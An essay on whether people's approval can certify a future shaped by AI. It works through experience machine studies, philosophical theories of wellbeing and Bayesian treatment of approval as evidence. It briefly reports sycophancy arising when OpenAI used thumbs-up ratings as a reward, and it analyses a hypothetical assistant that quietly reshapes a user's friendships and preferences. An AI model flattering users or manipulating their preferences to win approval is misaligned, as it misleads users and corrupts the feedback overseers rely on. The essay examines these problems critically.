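# Can people's approval certify a future shaped by AI? The evidence from experience machine studies

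## What it would mean for approval to certify a future

In experience machine studies, people choose between a pleasant simulated life and a real one. Philosophers first used this choice to test theories of wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. The studies also matter for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right things, because developers often train and judge their systems by whether people approve of the results. If people's answers depend on how a researcher puts the question, their approval of a life arranged by an AI system may depend on similarly incidental details.

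Suppose a freelance translator starts using an AI assistant. Over three years, it takes over most of the translating and leaves her the client meetings. It suggests people to see and drafts her messages to them, and over time she stops seeing two old friends regularly and starts seeing four new ones. In the evenings, it offers her games, films and long conversations fitted to her taste. When the company that runs the assistant asks how she likes her life now, she sincerely answers that she likes it a lot.

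Her answer is an endorsement, a person's stated approval of an outcome, a life or a future. The kind of endorsement depends partly on when she gives it. In-the-moment approval is given at the time, like a thumbs-up on one of the assistant's replies. Retrospective endorsement comes after she has lived with the results, if she looks back after ten years, lost friends and rusty skill included, and still says the change was good. Reflective endorsement is approval that survives relevant information and careful thought. She gives it if she learns how the assistant picked her new friends, considers the other lives open to her, and still approves. She might give any one of these and withhold the others.

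Some people propose approval as an alignment target, either as what an AI system should bring about or as the standard by which others should judge the system. This works only if approval certifies outcomes, meaning that it gives sufficient grounds for accepting that an outcome is good for the people in it.

### Making, indicating and permitting

Approval could *make* the outcome good. On this view, the translator's life goes well because she endorses it, much as blue is her favourite colour because she prefers it. Once the company knows that she endorses her life, it has no further fact to check.

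Approval could instead be *evidence* that the outcome is good, much as a patient's report is evidence that a treatment helped. The patient is well placed to know and usually right, but can be mistaken about whether the treatment helped.

Approval could instead give *permission*. The translator has authority over her own evenings, so other people should mostly leave her arrangements alone even if they make her life worse. A man is entitled to spend his savings on a leaking boat, but that doesn't make it a good purchase.

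Only the first two roles are relevant to certification. Approval certifies a life outright if it makes the life good, but if it is evidence that the life is good, it certifies the life only when the evidence is strong enough. Permission determines who may decide, not whether the decision turned out well. It also can't cover everyone a future affects. The translator can permit changes to her own week, but she can't give permission on behalf of the friends she stopped seeing, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born.

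It is easy to confuse approval as permission with approval as evidence. A company may present a signed agreement from every user as proof that the users are better off. The agreement might well justify providing the service, but it gives an outsider very little evidence about how the users' lives are going.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floated in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life. He returned to the scenario in *The Examined Life* (1989), where the experiences available include bringing about world peace and loving someone who loves you back.

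He attached a number of stipulations. Most of them remove a reason for refusing that has nothing to do with the value of reality.

| Stipulation | Version | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The user can choose from a large library of other people's experiences | Both | Fear of a dull or badly chosen programme |
| Once inside, the user does not know that she is in the machine | Both | Pleasure spoiled by the knowledge that it is fake |
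| Everyone else can plug in too | Both | A duty to stay outside and help |
| Distress just before plugging in does not count | 1974 | Refusal out of short-term dread |
| Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines | 1989 | Distrust of whoever runs them |
| An optional random device adds uncertainty | 1989 | Boredom with a life fixed in advance |
| The alternative is not a life of torture or anything like it | 1989 | Plugging in merely to escape |

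The two versions differ in their timing. In the 1974 version, the user programmes two years at a stretch, then spends ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank choosing the next two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes this as plugging in for two years, though Nozick's question was already about a whole life. The interruptions affect people's answers. According to the same entry, when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 text, 9% of those who refused said something like coming out every two years would be depressing. That worry is sensible but irrelevant to Nozick's question, and in the 1989 version he drops the breaks and asks about the rest of one's life. He does not object there to a short visit, which might teach a person something or give harmless pleasure.

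He asked whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that their refusal showed that other things do matter to them. He argued that people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, and that they want to be a certain sort of person. He also set aside whether we can know that we are not already in such a machine, and whether the experiences inside it amount to a real world of their own.

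Three families of theory give different verdicts on the machine.

Mental state theories hold that a person's wellbeing depends only on how her experiences feel from the inside. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. On these theories, if the machine gives someone better experiences than the outside world would, life in it is better for her, and she is making a mistake if she refuses it for her own sake.

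Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what she wants. On this view, the machine is bad for people who want contact with reality and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, good for the minority who want to plug in.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Life in the machine lacks several of these, so on these theories it is worse in those respects, even if the person enjoys it and strongly approves of it.

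In 1989 Nozick came close to an objective list theory. He denied that the machine's fault was failing to give people what they desire, and wrote that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". On that view, people refuse the machine because they have noticed a value that reality has whether or not they refuse.

In the scenario, a person's approval also depends on when she is asked. She may turn the offer down before entry, but once inside she will approve heartily, because she believes that she has written the novel and that her friends love her. Nozick asked people outside the tank, who know what the machine is, whereas the translator's company asks someone who already lives with the result. The translator's case is milder, because her new friends are real people and she knows that she uses an assistant. But she knows little about how it chose them, and she can't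 see the life she would have had without it.

### Why an answer may follow the starting point

Philosophers who use the experience machine to argue against hedonism already treat people's judgements as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two forms of the argument. In the deductive form, most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism is therefore false. This doesn't follow, because most people value wealth too, and that doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. The better form is an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to many people for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it really is valuable.

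An inference of that kind is weaker if other explanations also fit people's answers. Such explanations have emerged because answers to the scenario change when experimenters change which life counts as the present one. Three biases recur in this work.

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for an option because it is the current one. For example, someone might stay for years on an electricity tariff that she would reject if choosing afresh. Staying put to avoid the real expense or trouble of switching is not inappropriate, so it does not count as bias.

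Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary or irrelevant reference point on a judgement. If a shop crosses out £200 on a jacket's label and writes £90, the jacket looks cheap to people who would have called £90 expensive without the crossed-out price, even if nobody ever paid £200.

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts differently. Shoppers may prefer mince labelled "80% lean" to the same mince labelled "20% fat".

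All of them could have affected the translator's answer. After three years, the new arrangement is her status quo. The company may have asked her to compare it with the worst month of her old working life, which is an anchor. It may have written "time the assistant has given back to you" instead of "work you no longer do". So she might have said yes whether her life was going well or badly.

### Approval as evidence

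Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes "either way" exact. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. Call every outcome that is not good "bad". Then:

**odds that the outcome is good, given approval = prior odds × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad)**

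P(approve | good) is the probability that a person approves of an outcome if it is good, and P(approve | bad) is the probability if it is bad. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which alone determines how strongly approval counts as evidence that the outcome is good.

Suppose an evaluator thinks an arrangement is 50% likely to be good before asking people whether they approve of it. Suppose also that people approve of 90% of good arrangements and 30% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 50 good arrangements and 50 bad ones, they would approve of 45 good ones and 15 bad ones. Since 45 of the 60 approved arrangements are good, approval raises the probability that an arrangement is good from 50% to 75%.

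Now suppose that a system becomes so good at pleasing people that 90% approve of its bad outcomes as well. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the posterior, the probability after taking the approval into account, stays at 50%. Overall approval has meanwhile risen from 60% to 90%. A company watching only that figure would see a large improvement, even though the survey no longer distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A complaint, which with the first set of numbers lowers the probability that the arrangement is good to 12.5%, now leaves it at 50% too.

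A weaker bias can also make approval less useful as evidence. Suppose familiarity raises approval of good arrangements to 95% and of bad ones to 80%. Approval then raises an evaluator's confidence that an arrangement is good from 50% to only about 54%. Status quo bias, anchoring and framing can weaken approval as evidence in this way, because they raise the chance of a yes for reasons unrelated to whether the outcome is good. In the extreme case, the person inside Nozick's machine approves whatever the truth about the value of her life, so her approval doesn't help us decide between the theories.

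Certification requires much stronger evidence than a small increase in confidence does. Raising the probability that a future is good from 50% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 19. If people approve of 90% of good outcomes, they would have to approve of fewer than 5% of bad ones to reach that ratio. A lower prior makes certification even harder. From a prior of 10%, the ratio of 3 in the first example raises the probability to only 25%.

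Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. Two independent approvals with a ratio of 3 each would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the same default or wording influenced both people, the second approval adds less evidence, possibly none. OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. People agreed about 80% of the time with rankings an AI model produced by applying the Spec. OpenAI noted that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect preferences the model had learned from other people.

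The hard part of estimating how often people approve of bad outcomes is, in practice, identifying the bad outcomes without relying on approval, or at least not on the same approval. People who think approval has the making role, meaning that it makes an outcome good, can skip this step because they think an outcome with the right kind of approval can't be bad. Everyone else needs a second source of information about how lives are going. They also need to know that the person judging has stayed the same, because an AI system can change that person.

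### Approval in developers' own standards

AI developers already use approval as a standard. In a common training method, people rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and further training steers the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. OpenAI also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, and found, in a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that the changes had weakened the signal holding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in check. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish standards that go beyond users' immediate reactions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for attention to users' long-term flourishing. They count reliance on the model as acceptable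 where a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as her decision. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

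These standards describe what the companies are aiming at. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. The standards also rest on something nobody observes directly, since "would endorse" refers to an answer the user has not given. OpenAI's way around this is to have the model ask. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports an example from the Spec in which a user who once told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model breaks the Spec if it orders the cake straight away or flatly refuses. It should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. This leaves the decision to him, and it works because he stated his considered view beforehand. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples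 have answers too obvious to guide anyone through the difficult cases. The translator's case is difficult because she never told the assistant which friends she wanted to keep.

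## Philosophical arguments about when approval makes a life good

Hardly any philosophers think that sincerely approving of your life is enough to make it good. Even those who give approval the largest role in wellbeing attach conditions about what the person knows, how she acquired her standards, or what she would say if she were better placed to judge. For the translator with the AI assistant, these conditions determine what the company would have to check besides her answer before concluding that her life is going well.

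*The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, draws on a history by the philosopher L. W. Sumner to explain how preferences came to be so closely tied to wellbeing. Twentieth-century policymakers cared about happiness but thought nobody could measure it, so economists used people's choices as a stand-in. Over the following decades, economists and philosophers came to treat getting what one prefers as wellbeing itself and lost sight of the original reason for looking at choices. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings because they are easy to collect could similarly go from using approval as evidence to treating it as the goal.

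### Sumner: informed and autonomous satisfaction

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) divides mental states into feelings, desires and judgements. Hedonism bases wellbeing on feelings and desire theories base it on desires, which leaves room for a theory based on a person's judgement of her own life. Sumner's theory comes close, but it also requires her to experience her life as satisfying. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) writes that a life goes well for someone who can "endorse or affirm it" in terms of her own priorities.

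Sumner reaches his view by rejecting two others, desire theory and hedonism. Desire theory counts a person's desire as satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not she ever finds out. Her wish might come true on the other side of the world, or after she has died, and Sumner can't see how that benefits her. He concludes that nothing makes a person's life better or worse unless it affects her experience. Hedonism meets that requirement, but he objects that it counts only experience. Someone who discovers that her friends were only acting feels hurt and angry, and the natural explanation is that she cared how they really felt about her.

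Sumner is wary of using Nozick's machine to make this point. People who imagine floating in a tank also imagine power failures and sadistic operators, so a refusal is hard to interpret. He also thinks it "excessively puritanical" to say that reality is always better for us than illusion, and sees nothing obviously wrong with an occasional evening in a harmless simulation. But he thinks a theory of wellbeing has to respect the fact that people sometimes care, for their own sake, about whether their experiences are real. In 1992 he tentatively suggested defining enjoyment so that it depends on the outside world, which would mean that a person enjoys a game of tennis only if she is actually playing tennis.

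By the time of his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics*, Sumner had settled on two conditions. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) sets out and criticises both. The first is that a person's satisfaction with the parts of her life that matter to her must be informed. It must not rest on false beliefs, and she knows enough when no further information would change her assessment. The second is that her satisfaction must be autonomous. Sumner argues that we hesitate to take a beggar without hope at his word when he says he is satisfied because indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered the standards by which he judges. The beggar never had the chance to form values of his own, even if the values he has aren't mistaken.

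The translator could fail either condition. If learning how the assistant chose her new friends would change her mind, her satisfaction is uninformed. The autonomy condition is harder to check, because the assistant may have changed what she expects of a friend, and telling her more facts would not undo that.

Petersen challenges Sumner's theory with a familiar case. A businessman dies believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving, when in fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children only want the car and his partner is embezzling. Sumner's conditions imply that this happy man's life was not going well. But if he had learned the truth while he was alive, he might have called those years a farce or said that they were great anyway. Sumner holds that neither reaction is the right one and that the verdict is up to him.

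Petersen then asks what happens if the man changes his mind again. Suppose he learns the truth at fifty and disowns the deceived years. At seventy, knowing the same facts but valuing different things, he decides those years were good after all. Both judgments are informed and autonomous, and Sumner's theory does not settle which one has authority. If the latest judgment always does, then how well the man lived in his forties can keep changing until he dies.

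A second case in Petersen counts against the information condition. A stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks off, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on Petersen's reading of the condition, it did not make your life go worse at the time. That is very hard to accept. Petersen notes that Sumner mentions a weaker position, on which happiness based on false beliefs still counts, but for less. This is more believable, but it gives up the claim that information is necessary for wellbeing. The translator's ignorance would then reduce the value of her satisfaction without cancelling it, and a defender of the position would have to say by how much.

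Sumner's account of wellbeing relies heavily on the person's own verdict. In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism about wellbeing, when more moderate forms are available.

### Dworkin: no benefit without endorsement

The legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave endorsement a different role. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he describes living well as responding in the right way to the right challenge. A life is then like a performance, whose value depends partly on the motives behind it. *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton 2002) explains that, on this view, a goal, project or relationship can contribute to the success of a person's life only if she identifies with it. If she believes that another life open to her would be plainly better, she lacks what Dworkin calls ethical integrity, and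 her present activities do not benefit her, however well she does them.

Dworkin therefore holds that a friendship or a career does a person no good unless she endorses it. Her endorsement is not a bonus added to a benefit she already had. But he does not think endorsement is enough. As Clayton stresses, Dworkin thinks the quality of what people pursue matters too. Playing the piano well might improve a person's life if she accepts its value, while lying in front of the television might not, even if she approves of it.

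If an arrangement can be good for people only when they endorse it, as Dworkin claims, then disapproval is stronger evidence than approval. Suppose that people endorse every arrangement that is good for them and 60% of those that are not. An evaluator who initially thinks an arrangement is 50% likely to be good should raise that estimate to 62.5% if people endorse it and lower it to zero if they don't. Someone who accepts Dworkin's claim can therefore rule out futures that people reject, but needs another measure of quality to choose among the futures they accept.

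In practice, a person's refusal is less final than this, because they may endorse the choice later. Dworkin discusses a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons and who later accepts that they made his life better. If later endorsement counts, an AI system could justify overriding someone now by predicting that they will come to approve. Clayton reports that Dworkin guards against this by counting a change of heart only if it comes from the person's reflective appreciation of the merits of different lives. If a system wore down the translator's capacity to compare friendships, her later approval would therefore not count.

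Milder steering is harder to judge. Clayton considers a government that subsidises activities it thinks valuable. Subsidies change the price of each option without removing any, and he argues that people can still identify what matters to them as long as the subsidies are not large enough to inhibit their deliberation. The assistant similarly made it easy for the translator to see four people and left her to make the effort with two others. By Clayton's test, tilting her choices in this way does not by itself invalidate her endorsement. The company would have to find out whether she could still have weighed the friendships for herself.

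Dworkin's view also has trouble with people who change their minds for good reasons. A nun who has embraced her vocation for forty years may lose her faith a month before she dies. It seems wrong that one month's rejection could cancel forty years of benefit. But if it can't, her endorsement at the time was enough to secure the benefit, even though she now thinks, after reflection, that she was mistaken.

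### Railton's adviser and the AI version

Actual approval can also rest on a simple mistake. Bronsteen and colleagues give the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of liquid soap, thinking it is lemonade. She wants to drink it, but it would do her no good. They report that, for this reason, most philosophers who tie wellbeing to desire now appeal to the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

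Peter Railton's 1986 version is the best known. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

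The definition has two steps:

**X is good for a person A if and only if A-Plus, the fully informed and rational version of A, would want A to want X when in A's actual position.**

The second step matters because what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may not help Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus has no reason to want a medical textbook, since he already knows what it says, but he might well want Lonnie to read one. So Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus wants for someone who lacks his advantages. Those wants still come from Lonnie's own psychology, which is meant to ensure that the result is good for Lonnie in particular.

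In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, imagines a man who must pick one of two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who cares about what he wants would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI system to do this for humanity as a whole, by working out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

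Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation might fail to give an answer. People's wishes might spread out over many incompatible outcomes. They might also end up so unfamiliar that nobody today would accept them. He later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition was too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI system.

Both proposals replace a person's approval with a prediction about what an improved version of her would approve. The translator's actual approval is then only evidence of what the improved translator would say. Formal models of alignment that privilege one set of preferences must likewise specify which version of the person holds them.

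### Can one person compare all the lives?

In 1994 David Sobel argued that the fully informed adviser may not be possible even in principle. To compare two lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. Reading about parenthood, for example, won't tell her that, so she would have to live through each option. But some experiences are only possible for someone who hasn't lived the other lives. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who has known only her own community. An adviser who remembers living elsewhere can't have that person's experience, because part of it is having known no other way of life.

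A defender can suppose that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubts that this helps. An adviser who suddenly recovers the memories of a thousand lives might make poor judgments about them, or might be in no state to judge anything. If she has lived lives far richer than any open to the actual person, she might see that person's life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that ending it would be better.

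Connie Rosati (1995) argued that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. An adviser imagined as an improved version of someone would have to know how a monastery feels both to a devout novice and to a bored sceptic, but nobody can have both characters at once. Even if some mind could hold all these points of view, the person being advised could reasonably ask why its wishes should have authority over her, since the improvements may have left little that she recognises as herself.

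In 1988, J. David Velleman raised a different problem for an earlier theory by Richard Brandt, which held that a person's good depends on the desires that survive vivid exposure to the facts. Velleman pointed out that the same fact can move us differently depending on how it is presented. A patient deciding on an operation could look at a survival graph, watch a film of the surgery or read a former patient's diary, and each might leave her with a different preference even if all three were accurate. Requiring every fact to be represented vividly does not settle which form to use, so framing can still affect the judgement of a fully informed person.

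These objections are strongest against using an adviser to *define* what is good for someone, and weaker against a modest practical use. The translator could find out whether she misses her two old friends without surveying every possible human life. She could spend a month with the assistant's social suggestions switched off. She would then have recent experience of living both ways, so her comparison would be more informative than an answer given without the trial. It would still be only evidence of what is good for her, and her memory of the old arrangement might be unreliable.

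In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks what to do if idealisation is possible but has no single result. He imagines "Galaxy Joe", an enormously enhanced descendant of himself. He would not automatically trust Galaxy Joe, because whether he should depends on how Galaxy Joe came about. Some changes would count as insight and others as tampering, and people have to use their present values to tell them apart. Many routes of growth also look acceptable. One might begin with meditation and another with more study of physics, and the people who took them could end up disagreeing.

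One can hope that all reasonable ways of idealising a person's values lead to the same result, or accept that where they differ there is no fact about which is right. Carlsmith takes both responses seriously but thinks that neither removes the need to choose. A person can consult her possible idealised selves as she might consult several wise friends, but she will sometimes have to decide which to listen to. For an AI developer, choosing an idealisation procedure is therefore a decision about values. Two developers might both claim that their systems give people what they would endorse on reflection, yet those systems might build quite different futures.

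### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Fully informed people can still approve of a life that offers them too little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described how a person's preferences can shift, without her noticing, to fit what she can get. He called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately trying to want what one has, which some Stoics and Buddhists recommend and which leaves the person in charge of her own desires.

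Elster also proposed a way to separate adaptation from learning. Suppose a man who prefers the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. If his old preference returns when he moves back, he was just getting used to wherever he lived. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something from trying both. The test is rough, because he could also have become permanently used to the city. But it shows why changing the starting point in a study can help distinguish an informed preference from mere adjustment.

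In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum draws on the lives of real women. One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, and Jayamma seemed to accept this. If wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences, her lack of complaint makes the injustice look smaller than it was. Nussbaum instead uses a list of capabilities, the things people should be able to do and be, so that a deprived person's contentment does not count as proof that she has enough. She accepts that some adaptation is harmless, as when a child gives up the wish to fly like a bird.

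AI systems add a mechanism that Elster did not consider. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, observes that these systems can shape people's choices while responding to them, so they can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create or narrow. The fox's grapes were out of reach for reasons unrelated to the fox, but the translator's old friends became harder to reach partly because of the assistant. The assistant's maker then asks whether she is happy with the friends who remain.

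Other philosophers have defended adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner (2009) argued that many of them are rational, and his test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. Almost everyone's tastes and ambitions respond to what is possible, and a runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has not deceived herself. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) warned against dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives. If a disabled woman says she values her life as it is, and an outsider replies that she has merely adapted, the outsider is assuming that disability is bad and using that assumption to dismiss the best evidence against it.

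Barnes's warning applies to anyone who evaluates users of AI. An evaluator who assumes that every contented user has simply adapted their preferences will never learn from contented users. The company's critics can fairly discount the translator's answer only if they have independent evidence that something went wrong, such as concealed selection of her friends, shrinking options, or a preference that reverses when the old options return. Bruckner's test helps less here than it does with the runner, because the assistant may also have influenced the standards she uses when she reflects.

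### Gladness after the fact

Retrospective endorsement does not always show that a choice was right, even though the person has lived with the results and so seems less likely to approve hastily. Elizabeth Harman (2009) examined the argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." In one of her cases, taken from Derek Parfit, a teenage girl is thinking of having a baby now instead of waiting until she could give a child a better start. If she has the baby now, she will love her child and will reasonably be glad that she did not wait, but this does not show that she should go ahead.

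The argument fails because love attaches to particular people and things. The mother is glad because she loves this child, not because she judges this child superior to the one she might have had. Harman extends the point to hearing parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. They may correctly predict that without it their child will grow up deaf, value her life and be glad of their decision. But they can also predict that she will be glad if they choose the implant. Predicted gladness supports both choices, so it can't settle which to make, though the parents may have other good reasons for either.

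Similarly, the translator may love her four new friends and be sincerely glad she met them, but it doesn't follow that the assistant was right to let her old friendships lapse. If the assistant had left her alone, she might be just as glad of that.

Regret can be more informative than gladness. With the figures used earlier for familiarity, an evaluator who starts at 50% barely changes her estimate if people are glad, but lowers it to 20% if they have regrets. When people tend to grow attached to whatever they have, their regret is stronger evidence than their gladness. A company that reports only average satisfaction hides how many people have regrets, which is the more useful part of its survey.

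L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a difficulty that arises before the choice. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Paul compares them to an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all tell you that it's wonderful and that they would never go back. But you can't imagine what it is like, and your friends are judging it by the tastes they have as vampires. Paul argues that becoming a parent has the same structure.

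A person facing such a choice therefore has no neutral way to rank her present preferences against her future ones. If she uses her present preferences, she may refuse something she would have come to treasure, but if she uses her future ones, she may have to accept any change that leaves her content, including Nozick's machine. Paul suggests that she can choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become. Critics reply that she could also look at how such choices usually turn out, for example by comparing the wellbeing of people like her who did and did not have children. Paul objects that if she relies on such figures to decide, she stops choosing from her own point of view. This matters less for an outside evaluator, who was never choosing from her point of view. But the figures must still measure something other than people's approval by the standards the change produced.

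### The machine and desire theories

Philosophers commonly say that the experience machine refutes hedonism but not desire theories, since most people want contact with reality, which the machine doesn't provide. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this division because a person who wants to plug in is a problem for desire theories.

A man who knows exactly what the machine is and wants only pleasant experiences would get everything he wants inside it, so on a desire theory he would be as well off as anyone could be. Yet he would be living the same friendless life in the tank that seemed poor for Nozick's refusers. If our reaction to the tank shows that something would be missing from their lives, it is hard to see why nothing would be missing from his. The problem gets worse if the machine could also remove a refuser's wish for reality, because on some desire theories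 it could then improve her life by first changing what she wants.

Requiring full information does not obviously solve the desire theory's problem, since this man already knows the facts and may keep his preference however much more he thinks about it. Sumner's theory has the same problem. Once inside, the man has false beliefs about where he is, but if someone told him the truth he could say, like the cheerful version of the deceived businessman, that it was a great life anyway. A desire theorist can accept this result. Anyone who can't accept it is pushed towards Nozick's 1989 view that the value of reality does not depend on anyone's wanting it.

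### What each view needs from the data

The philosophical disagreement affects what an experiment on the machine could show. Hedonists and objective list theorists do not need people's approval to be stable, because they do not define wellbeing in terms of approval. If people's answers change depending on whether they imagine starting inside or outside the machine, both groups lose some evidence about which theory is correct, but they keep their measures of how a given life is going.

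Shifting answers are a more serious problem for a theory built on actual desires. If a woman wants the machine when she already lives in it and rejects it when she doesn't, the theorist has to say which desire determines her good. Dworkin's account also requires stability, at least in the belief that no other available life would be plainly better, and he needs to know whether reflection or pressure produced that belief.

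Sumner requires approval to be informed and autonomous. He counts a person as informed if no new information would change her assessment. Changing which option comes first in a survey, or which one is presented as the status quo, may give her no new information relevant to her good. She could therefore pass his test and still give opposite verdicts in two versions of the same survey, even if both told her the whole truth about the machine. So his theory also needs approval to be stable across such changes, although he does not list stability as a condition.

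Testing Railton's and Yudkowsky's accounts requires knowing how people's judgments change as they learn more. If participants who start from different points give more similar answers after getting better information and more time, there is some reason to think that an informed adviser would have a settled view. If their answers stay as far apart as before, that supports Carlsmith's worry that what people would endorse on reflection may depend on where the reflection began.

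## Experiments that reverse the starting point

A reversal design swaps which option is the present state. People who judge the options themselves will choose the same life wherever they start, but those who favor what they already have will tend to stay where they are. Adam Kolber applied the idea to Nozick's machine in 1994 by asking whether someone already connected would disconnect. *The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), set out a general test for status quo bias. Researchers who study the machine have since borrowed the test's name and part of its reasoning.

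### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted to know why many people think that a safe way of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. They suspected status quo bias, partly because psychologists and economists had found signs of it in many other settings. In one experiment, people imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among four investments. When the researchers added that much of the money was already in one of the four, that investment became much more popular, although switching would have cost almost nothing. Californian electricity customers also tended to prefer what they already had. Of those with a reliable, expensive supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable supply that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own supply and 5.8% wanted the reliable one.

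To check a judgement for this bias, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. She takes a change that someone thinks would make things worse overall, such as raising average intelligence.
2. She asks him about a change in the opposite direction, in this case lowering it.
3. If he thinks that this would make things worse too, she asks him why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
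4. If he has no good explanation, she has reason to suspect status quo bias.

The burden of proof therefore falls on the person who rejects both changes. Bostrom and Ord argue that this person is claiming to be at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. If height on a long, hilly path represents how good things are, he is claiming to stand on a hilltop. Few points on the path are hilltops, so he needs a reason to think he is on one.

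The translator could face the same challenge. Suppose her assistant suggests ten social events a month, and she thinks both eight and twelve would be worse. If she spent a year adjusting the number until it suited her, she has a good explanation for preferring ten. But if an engineer picked ten because it is a round number, it would be quite a coincidence for ten to suit her best, and her contentment with it may come partly from habit.

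Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of meeting the challenge. Evolution may have set the present level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. The change may be too burdensome to make, which could be why the United States keeps its old units of measurement. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or someone may hold that we should only benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, so we have no moral reason to create cleverer people. They argue that none of these justifies opposing higher intelligence.

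They accept that the present level is sometimes best. If everyone were four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, with no obvious benefit to compensate. A person can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. Someone who thinks that parents already have too much control over their children's traits can consistently oppose giving them more.

### The double reversal test

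Someone might reject both an increase and a decrease just to avoid the upheaval. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test that takes this into account, and they explain it with a story.

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and threatens to cause mild brain damage in everyone. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord expect us to agree that people should use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become cleverer than they were before the accident if nobody does anything. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether people should put poison back in the water to keep their intelligence at its current level.

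Poisoning the water seems absurd. Leaving it alone has the same consequences as using the therapy in a world where the accident never happened. So someone who approves of the therapy and refuses to poison the water has a strong reason to think that raising intelligence would have been good even without the accident.

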